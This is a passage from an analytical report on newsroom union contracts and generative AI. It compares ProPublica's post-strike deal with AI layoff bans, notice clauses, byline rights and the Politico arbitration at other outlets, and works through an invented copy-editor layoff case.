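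The union also won terms on office attendance and health insurance, which had little part in the public campaign. ProPublica can require staff to be in the office no more than two days a week until September 2029, when it can raise that to three. The contract also locks in health insurance that the union says saves members with dependents thousands of dollars a year. Management may not have objected much to the insurance terms, since its spokesperson told Poynter on the day of the strike that it wanted a contract to "cement the strong pay and benefits" it already provided.

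The clause on office days is a temporary promise about something managers usually like to control. ProPublica could have dealt with AI layoffs in the same way, by banning them for only three years. Whether either side suggested this is unknown.

### What the union asked for and what it got

The table compares the union's demands with management's position before the strike and with the results that the union announced.

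| Issue | What the union wanted | Management's position before the strike | What the union announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI layoffs | A ban | Extra severance for AI-related layoffs, but no ban | No mention of a ban or of severance |
| New AI tools | Bargaining as issues arose | Rejected this | A committee that includes union members |
| Refusing an AI tool | A right to refuse in good faith without discipline | Rejected this | No mention |
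| AI standards and disclosure | Binding contract language | Published principles outside the contract | A duty to keep an AI policy that commits to transparency and human involvement |
| Monitoring of AI use, and sale of work for AI training | Limits on both in a platform shared with other unions; unclear whether the Guild proposed them to ProPublica | Unknown | No mention |
| Discipline and dismissal | Just cause | Offered its own version | Just cause |
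| Choice of whom to lay off | A seniority rule | Had not accepted one | No mention of seniority; a 14-month recall list |
| General pay | Raises that match the cost of living | Said its pay already exceeded that of many newsrooms | Raises of 13% to 24% over four years and minimum salaries from $75,000 |
| Pay gaps | Higher pay for local reporters and business staff | Unknown | Individual raises for about 15% of members |

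The contract could include terms that the announcement leaves out, but this is much less likely for some demands than for others. Nieman Lab reported in March that the Guild would walk out if ProPublica did not agree to a ban on AI layoffs. If the Guild had won that ban, it would almost certainly have put it near the top of its announcement. Seniority was also among the complaints that The NewsGuild published on the day of the strike, so its absence from the announcement suggests that it is not in the contract either.

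The right to refuse an AI tool had received less publicity. The two sides might have agreed on a weak version that the union didn't think worth announcing. The same could be true of management's offer of extra severance and its promise not to make digital replicas of employees' work.

Going by the table, the union did well on pay and discipline. It won a process for discussing AI and some commitments about its use, but apparently no guarantee that people would keep their jobs.

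### What the AI clauses can do

In April, Mark Olalde of the bargaining committee told Sato that the union was trying to "enshrine" some of ProPublica's AI guidelines in the contract. It partly succeeded. The contract requires ProPublica to maintain an AI policy that commits it to transparency about its use of AI and to "human involvement in the implementation of any AI tools".

Both commitments resemble promises in management's public principles, so management probably gave up little by agreeing to them. It did make some concession by putting them in a four-year contract, a step Tyson Evans had resisted when he spoke to CJR in April.

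Management can probably rewrite the AI policy, within limits. The NewsGuild described a duty to maintain "an AI policy", which is not the same as a duty to keep the principles of March 2026. On that reading, ProPublica could change its rules on AI illustrations, for example, as long as the policy still committed it to transparency and human involvement. Abolishing the policy would break the contract. It is unclear whether managers must consult the union or the new committee before making changes.

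The two commitments are also open to interpretation. "Transparency" could mean telling readers when AI helped produce a story, telling staff which tools the company uses, or both. "Human involvement in the implementation" could mean that a person has to check what a tool produces, or only that people take part in choosing the tool and setting it up. The second would be a very weak promise, because people have to do that with any new software. The contract may define these terms more precisely than the announcement does.

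The committee's role is most likely advisory. According to The NewsGuild, union members on the committee "will have a say in issues related to technology", and a union that had won a veto would probably have used a stronger phrase. During the strike, Agnel Philip, the unit's chair, had asked for a seat at the table, which the committee provides. How useful it is will depend on details that the union hasn't published, such as whether management must tell the committee about a new tool before buying it, and whether management must wait for the committee's opinion.

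If ProPublica adopted a system for sorting readers' tips, like the one it began exploring through its Lenfest fellowship, the committee could discuss it and point out, for example, that it was missing tips from people who wrote in poor English. Managers would have to follow their own policy on transparency and human involvement, but nothing in the announced terms would stop them from going ahead over the committee's objections. If they then laid off someone who used to sort tips, that person would go on the recall list. The just cause clause would be unlikely to help, because such clauses normally cover discipline and not layoffs for business reasons.

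The union might also have given up some bargaining rights in the contract. Employers often insist on a management rights clause, in which a union agrees in advance that the company can make certain decisions alone. Before July, ProPublica had a legal duty to bargain over the effects of AI on its staff. A broad clause could have reduced that duty and left the committee as the main place to raise objections. With a narrow clause, the union would also keep its right to bargain.

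### Did the strike produce the deal?

The timing suggests that the strike helped. The two sides had negotiated for 28 months without reaching a contract, then finished one in less than four months after the strike. They reached a tentative agreement even sooner, since members had to vote on it, but the union did not give the date in its announcement.

The deal might have come that summer anyway, and statistics on other new unions give a rough idea of how likely that was. Half of the bargaining units that formed in California in 2024 still had no first contract by the spring of 2026, according to *State of the Unions 2025* (2026), a report from the UCLA Institute for Research on Labor and Employment. The other half had therefore finished within about 21 months on average. If negotiations ended at a steady rate, any one of them would have about a 12% chance of ending within a given 114-day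 period, so a coincidence is fairly unlikely, though far from impossible.

This estimate is probably too low for ProPublica, because unions tend to strike late in the talks, when the two sides have settled the easier subjects and only a few hard ones remain. By April, discipline and pay were probably smaller obstacles than AI and layoffs, so a contract might well have been close.

The one-day strike made the threat of more strikes more credible, and that threat may have mattered more than the strike itself. The bargaining committee could call the four remaining strike days when they would embarrass ProPublica most. "We are not going away until we get this contract," Susan DeCarava of the NewsGuild of New York told The Objective on the day of the strike.

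Management was under other pressure as well. The union's charge over the AI policy was pending at the NLRB. The NewsGuild also credited a petition and letter-writing efforts that drew thousands of supporters, along with recorded testimonials from members. ProPublica relies on donations, so it had some reason to worry about annoying thousands of readers. CJR reported that CBS and VTDigger, a small Vermont newsroom, had both ratified contracts with AI protections in the month before its article of 30 April. This made it harder for ProPublica to argue that a contract could not sensibly cover AI.

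The union may also have ended the dispute by lowering its demands. If it dropped the layoff ban and the seniority rule in June or July, that could explain the deal as well as anything management did. Olalde had said in April that the union had already made many concessions on AI. So the strike could have pushed management to settle sooner without making it more willing to accept the AI demands it disliked most. This is the most likely explanation for the terms the union announced, but the evidence for it is an incomplete list of terms and the order of events.

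The written proposals the two sides exchanged would be much better evidence. Negotiators usually date each proposal and sign off on clauses one by one, so the records should show which terms changed after 8 April and who changed them. Management's last pay offer before the strike would be especially useful, because nobody can tell what the strike gained for members without knowing what they would have received anyway. The records should also show when management first proposed the AI committee. If that was in May, the strike probably helped to win it, but if the committee was already in a draft from February, members could have had it without striking.

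## What have other newsroom unions won on AI, and can it be enforced?

Several newsroom unions had won bans on AI layoffs before the ProPublica Guild settled, apparently without one. No arbitrator appears to have ruled on such a ban, so it is hard to know how enforceable these bans are. Unions have had more success enforcing rules about notice, human review and bylines, because they can prove a violation without having to prove why an employer cut a job.

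Most newsroom contracts still don't mention AI. The NewsGuild says 57 of its 283 contracts do, or about one in five, Bauder reported in March 2026. An earlier NewsGuild article, apparently from the first half of 2025, counted "more than three dozen". The total has probably risen since March, when ProPublica's contract and several others with AI terms were still unsigned. These counts don't distinguish a discussion committee from a layoff ban, and they exclude other unions' contracts. They also don't apply to most American journalists, as only about one in six belonged to a union in 2022, according to a Pew survey cited by Columbia Journalism Review.

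### Bans on layoffs and pay cuts

In July 2024, the union for Mashable, PC Mag and Lifehacker reached a tentative contract with the sites' owner, Ziff Davis. It bars the company from laying off members or cutting their base pay as a result of using generative AI. Nieman Lab (2024) reported that this was the first outright protection of its kind the NewsGuild had won. Ziff Davis can still use AI to draft whole articles, but only "at the direction of and with the editorial review of human beings" with editing duties.

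The Ziff Davis union had only about 60 members, but it could threaten to strike at a time that would hurt the company. Talks turned in the union's favor after members authorized a walkout during Amazon's Prime Day sales, when the sites publish roughly 100 shopping articles, most with links that earn them money.

ABC News agreed in early 2025 not to lay off "current employees" because of generative AI. The three-year contract may not protect people hired later, depending on how it defines that phrase. If it doesn't, the protected group will shrink whenever one of its members leaves.

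The Texas Tribune, a nonprofit like ProPublica, agreed in May 2026 not to replace union journalists with AI, according to Hoodline's *Austin-Based Tribune Staff Score Big With AI Shields And Fat Raises* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of other outlets' reporting. Union members who aren't journalists would get eight extra weeks of severance if they lost their jobs to AI. ProPublica's unit also combines journalists with business staff, so a similar split was possible there. It would have protected reporters, whom AI was unlikely to replace anyway, and offered only extra severance to some of the people whose work was more exposed to AI.

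The broadest ban covers five McClatchy newspapers in Washington state and Idaho, whose staff ratified a three-year contract by 30 June 2026, about a month after their one-day strike. The company cannot use AI to replace staff, lower their pay or reduce their hours, according to Salish Current's *Bellingham Herald union members ratify new contract after strike* (2026). Without the rule on hours, an employer could make a full-time job part-time and say it had laid nobody off. AI also cannot do union members' work without their "direct control". The Stand's *Workers at five PNW newspapers ratify contract* (2026) describes the same rule as requiring "direct oversight", which might be a much weaker requirement.

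Small differences in wording could decide a case. CalMatters' 2025 contract forbids replacing any employee's position with AI, while The Sacramento Bee's forbids only layoffs that AI "directly" leads to.

### Severance, notice and committees

Politico's 2024 contract with the Washington-Baltimore News Guild has detailed AI rules but leaves the company most of its freedom. Under the contract, Politico "may adopt new AI technology". The contract banned AI layoffs only for its first 15 months, which ended in the spring of 2025. Since then, Politico has had to "seek to accomplish" any AI-related staff cuts by leaving jobs empty when people quit. That would be hard to enforce because it only commits Politico to try.

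A Politico employee who loses a job to new AI technology gets longer health coverage and ten weeks' severance on top of the usual amount. Politico must also offer retraining where practicable and consider that person first for open jobs in the unit.

Politico must give the union 60 days' notice before introducing AI that will "materially and substantively impact" members' duties, and must bargain over the effects if the union asks. Politico can then go ahead with its final proposal even if the union still objects. ABC News must also give notice and negotiate. At many McClatchy newspapers, the notice period for new technology is normally 30 days, Mills Rodrigo reported.

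Committees are the weakest of these arrangements. ABC's management has to meet the union twice a year to discuss AI. Politico's labor-management committee meets every quarter and may discuss AI, but it can't change the contract, and the union can't take the committee's disagreements to arbitration. When managers at The New York Times offered a discussion committee in place of the union's AI proposals, Isaac Aronow, an editor who co-chairs an AI subcommittee there, pointed out that the newsroom already had one. He said in NewsGuild's *Inside AI negotiations at The New York Times* that colleagues covered by the same committee language had found it inadequate without strict enforcement and a requirement for the union's agreement. Aronow was on the union's bargaining committee and so had a reason to play down management's offer, but his complaint would apply equally to the advisory committee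 that ProPublica's staff probably got.

### Bylines, disclosure and human review

A byline clause lets journalists take their names off work they object to. Politico's contract has one: "An employee's byline or credit line shall not be used over their protest." Members can use this right without waiting for an arbitrator.

McClatchy inadvertently tested these clauses in 2026 when it introduced its "content scaling agent," a tool that runs on Anthropic's Claude model and summarizes and repackages reporters' articles. The Sacramento Bee's staff, who had ratified a contract with AI provisions in February, withheld their names from the tool's articles. The newspaper credited the editor instead and disclosed the use of AI, CJR reported. The Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which had no union at the time, labeled its AI-assisted articles "Reporting by" followed by the reporter's name. Kathy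 Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, said the company would use reporters' bylines on AI-generated content wherever a union contract didn't prohibit it.

The same company was using the same tool in both places, so the contract probably explains most of the difference. Staff at the Centre Daily Times seem to have concluded the same. They unionized and, by August, had an agreement letting them withhold their bylines from AI-assisted stories without penalty, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

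Journalists at two Ohio newspapers owned by USA Today Co. used a similar right that autumn. They announced that for 14 days from 28 October, a period that included the midterm elections, they would withhold their bylines from stories featuring a chatbot called DeeperDive. The chatbot summarizes the newspapers' coverage, and the union said it broke the company's rule that a person must be involved before computer-generated content appears.

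A company can still publish an article after a reporter takes their name off it, and removing the name may hurt the reporter. Reporters at the Idaho Statesman worried that if they refused to put their names on AI-generated stories, they would fall behind in page views, which their managers tracked.

Other clauses set standards for content. Under the Washington and Idaho contract, McClatchy must tell readers when it uses AI and cannot publish AI-generated material without human review. The company also cannot impersonate journalists, force them to rely on AI as a source of fact, or discipline them for a chatbot's mistakes. ProPublica's AI principles offer journalists no similar protection against discipline.

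### The Politico arbitration

The best evidence that a union can enforce AI clauses comes from Politico, where the PEN Guild represents the journalists. In August 2024, six months after its contract took effect, the union filed grievances over two products.

The first, Live Summaries, used AI to cover the Democratic National Convention and later the vice presidential debate. The summaries appeared prominently on Politico's homepage without human editing and outside its normal publishing system. The union alleged in Talking Biz News that one used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's stylebook bars. It also said that Politico quietly removed errors instead of following its corrections procedure. The debate took place on 1 October 2024, so Politico seems to have used the feature again after the union complained.

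The second product, Capitol AI Report-Builder, let subscribers to Politico's paid policy service generate reports of about 500 words. Although the reports had headlines and cited articles by Politico's journalists, no editor reviewed them.

The union relied on two clauses. One required Politico to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing AI that would substantially affect members' duties. The other required AI-assisted newsgathering to have human oversight and comply with Politico's ethical standards. After a hearing in July 2025, the arbitrator ruled on 26 November that Politico had broken both.

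He found that both products contained errors that fell short of the newsroom's standards. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he accepted that AI was clearly faster. But if accuracy and accountability were the baseline, he wrote, AI as Politico had used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". That reasoning depends partly on how good the software was in 2024. A more accurate product might have met Politico's standards, but the company would still have had to notify the union and have someone oversee the results.

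The arbitrator seems to have read the contract generously. The oversight clause covers AI that assists newsgathering, "such as the collection, organization, recording or maintenance of information". Politico had a plausible argument that the clause didn't apply, because sending a summary straight to readers is publishing rather than newsgathering. It could also have argued that products that bypassed the journalists didn't change their duties. The union's account doesn't explain how he dealt with either point. He may have reasoned that covering a convention is the journalists' job, even if AI writes the summaries.

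After the ruling, the two sides spent months negotiating a remedy. In 2026 Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, according to the union's announcement in NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*, which mentions no payment to staff. The agreement gave the union more than the notice clause guaranteed, since Politico could have given 60 days' notice, bargained and launched the products anyway with an editor checking them. But Live Summaries was not running by then, so giving it up may not have been much of a concession.

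Enforcement was slow. The ruling came 15 months after the first grievances, long after the convention and the debate. Other arbitrators don't have to follow it, though lawyers at other newsrooms will cite it. The case also had nothing to do with layoffs. The union only had to show what Politico had published and what it had failed to do first, and much of that evidence had appeared on the homepage.

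The contract expires on 31 January 2027. Unless the parties renew or extend it, the right to take new disputes to arbitration ends on that date too.

### McClatchy's content scaling agent

The notice clauses at McClatchy have led to a longer and less conclusive fight. A journalist gives the company's AI tool the web address of one or more articles, and it rewrites them for other formats and audiences. McClatchy describes the tool on an internal page as "a writing partner that handles the mechanical work of content adaptation", according to TheWrap's *More Stories, More Inventory*.

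The Sacramento Bee's newsroom learned about the tool only when an editor asked a reporter to review an AI summary of a story the reporter had written. By the end of April 2026, unions at The Bee, The Miami Herald, The Kansas City Star, the Idaho Statesman and the Washington newspapers had filed grievances alleging that McClatchy had broken clauses requiring advance notice of major changes in technology.

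A McClatchy labor negotiator told the Sacramento union that the tool was meant to give journalists more time for original reporting, and the company told staff that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026). The unions disputed the tool's reliability and said the company's AI content had included information about sales at Washington businesses that had already closed.

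No ruling or settlement on these grievances had become public by early December 2026. Even a win might not change much, because the obvious remedy for failing to give notice is to give it and hold the discussions that should have come first. An arbitrator could order McClatchy to stop using the tool in the meantime, but the tool is now central to the company's plans.

The September layoffs raised a second possible claim, that McClatchy was replacing staff with AI. Bryan Clark, an opinion columnist at the Idaho Statesman who lost his job, said the union would go to arbitration "very quickly" if the company tried to use AI to make up for the missing journalists. McClatchy told the Idaho union that the cuts were not due to an inability to pay wages, which might make it harder for the company to argue later that it had no financial choice.

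The most recent dispute is over whether reporters must use the tool at all. In December, McClatchy told reporters at its five Washington and Idaho newspapers to create at least one AI summary a week of their earlier work or receive a verbal warning, according to Free Speech Center's *McClatchy forcing reporters to use AI at Wash., Idaho newspapers* (2026), which summarizes a Poynter report. The unions say the tool makes errors and the order violates their contracts.

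The contract's published terms don't clearly settle the question. They ban mandatory production quotas in performance reviews, and a weekly minimum looks like a quota, but McClatchy could argue that a warning isn't a performance review. The rule against forcing staff to rely on AI as a source of fact also doesn't clearly apply, because the reporters are summarizing articles they wrote themselves.

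The unions may do better by contesting the warnings as discipline, since the employer then has to prove just cause. Reporters who refuse the order would be taking a risk, because arbitrators usually expect employees to follow a disputed instruction and file a grievance, unless following it would put them in danger. The ProPublica Guild had proposed a right to refuse AI tools for this kind of situation, but management rejected it, which may have seemed a minor loss at the time.

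### Three copy editors: an invented example

No arbitrator seems to have ruled on an AI layoff ban, so a hypothetical case may help show how one would work. A newsroom whose ten copy editors edit 400 articles a week adopts an AI editing tool. A year later, it lays off three of them and says the budget requires it.

In American labor arbitration, the side that claims a breach of contract normally has to prove it. The main exception is for discipline cases, which doesn't apply here because these copy editors haven't been accused of anything. The union therefore has to prove a breach, whichever clause it uses.

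Under a layoff ban like the one at Ziff Davis, the union must show that the three editors lost their jobs as a result of AI. Their colleagues' workload would be good evidence. Before the layoffs, the ten editors each handled 40 articles a week. If the remaining seven still handle 400 in total, each handles about 57, or 43% more. Unless they are working much longer hours or editing less carefully, the AI tool is probably doing some of the work. If the newsroom has cut back to 280 articles, each editor still handles 40, and the budget explanation is much more plausible. The union could also ask for internal documents, because federal labor law generally entitles it to information it needs to enforce the contract.

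Management would answer that it would have made the cuts without the tool, and it would need budget figures to be convincing. Both sides could be right if a shortfall forced the newsroom to cut three people and the tool led it to choose copy editors over reporters. An arbitrator might decide that those layoffs were "a result of" AI, but probably not that AI had led to them "directly", the word in The Sacramento Bee's contract. If the union won, the usual remedy would be to reinstate the three with back pay.

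The timing of layoffs could matter as much as their cause. Under a 15-month ban like Politico's, if a tool arrived in the contract's sixth month and layoffs followed in its eighteenth, the ban wouldn't cover them, however strong the union's evidence was. Politico's contract also keeps an arbitrator from reviewing how many people the company lays off or whom it chooses, so its lawyers might argue that the company doesn't have to defend the decision.

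The Washington and Idaho rule on members' work would be easier to enforce. The union would have to prove only that AI was editing articles without a union member in control, not why anyone lost a job. The union would have a strong case if the tool's changes went straight to publication. If the seven remaining editors approved every change, management would probably be complying with the rule even with three fewer editors.

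To win extra severance, the union would again have to prove that AI caused the layoffs, but management would have less reason to fight. Under Politico's formula, an editor with six years' service would get 12 weeks' pay in an ordinary layoff and 22 weeks' in one caused by AI. At $1,500 a week, the difference is $15,000 each, or $45,000 for all three editors, compared with their combined salaries of $234,000 a year. A company might rather pay that than have its internal emails read out at a hearing. Politico's clause also requires that the layoff be caused by "new AI technology", so the company could argue that a tool it had used for a year was no longer new.

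Under a notice clause, the union would have to show that the tool substantially changed the editors' duties and that management introduced it without warning. By the time of the layoffs, it might be too late to file a grievance, because Politico's contract gives the union only 15 business days from when it learns of a problem. If management did give notice and bargain, it met its obligation, though records of those talks could still help with another claim. For example, a manager who had predicted in the talks that the tool would save three salaries would have trouble blaming the layoffs only on the budget a year later.

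A right to withdraw bylines would do little for copy editors, who rarely have them, and a newsroom that honestly labels its use of AI can still lay people off. A human review rule would require someone to check the tool's work but wouldn't determine how many people the newsroom must employ. In a committee, the union could ask managers to explain the cuts, but neither side would have to prove anything because no one would decide the dispute. Under the terms ProPublica's union announced, the three editors would have such a committee and 14 months on a recall list.

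### Disputes after the ProPublica strike

Managers at The New York Times made much the same argument as ProPublica's. Marc Lacey, a managing editor, called it "imprudent" to focus on adding restrictions to a contract when the technology was changing so fast. The union had asked for a share of licensing revenue, as well as disclosure and ethical rules. Management agreed not to make digital replicas of employees without permission. But at a session on 27 April, it rejected or altered most of the union's AI proposals, including a requirement for human oversight that resembles the newspaper's own published principles.

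The Times union was not seeking a new ban on AI layoffs. Aronow said its contract already had strong rules on automation and subcontracting that would protect members if managers tried to automate their jobs. Such older clauses may protect some newsrooms missing from the NewsGuild's count of AI contracts.

The Seattle Times' staff had won limits on AI's tasks but no job guarantee when they held a lunchtime picket outside the newspaper's offices on 30 September 2026, Kaste reported. McClatchy had accepted similar limits in Idaho during the winter. Under a draft clause there, generative AI "shall not be employed to perform newsgathering", according to Columbia Journalism Review. Employers seem more willing to keep AI out of work it does badly than to protect jobs it might soon be able to do.

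The Philadelphia Inquirer's staff approved a three-year contract in the autumn by 156 votes to 4. It bars the newspaper from using realistic AI-generated images or video for editorial purposes and from mimicking employees without their consent, and it lets employees remove their bylines from AI-generated content. The contract also requires that union members help develop and maintain AI tools and help create or check what the tools produce, according to Editor & Publisher's *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails*. This reserves some of the new work for members, which goes further than giving them a chance to comment.

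Reuters came closest to another strike. Its union members authorized a walkout in November 2026, after bargaining for more than a year and filing five charges with the NLRB (NewsGuild, *Unionized journalists at Reuters overwhelmingly authorize strike*, 2026). The two sides reached a tentative three-year deal on 7 December. It includes a 12% raise and new "guardrails on AI" (Lindsay, *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract*, 2026), but the terms of those guardrails are not yet public. The union, which represents nearly 300 people, planned to put the deal to a vote the next day (Roush, *Reuters union reaches tentative three-year deal*, 2026).

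None of the parties to these later disputes appears to have cited ProPublica's contract as a model. The NewsGuild mentioned ProPublica in March as one of the newsrooms where AI was a critical issue, but that was four months before the contract. Reuters' staff belong to the same union local as ProPublica's, so their negotiators presumably knew its terms. They had little reason to copy the AI clauses when McClatchy's journalists in Washington and Idaho had already won stronger ones.
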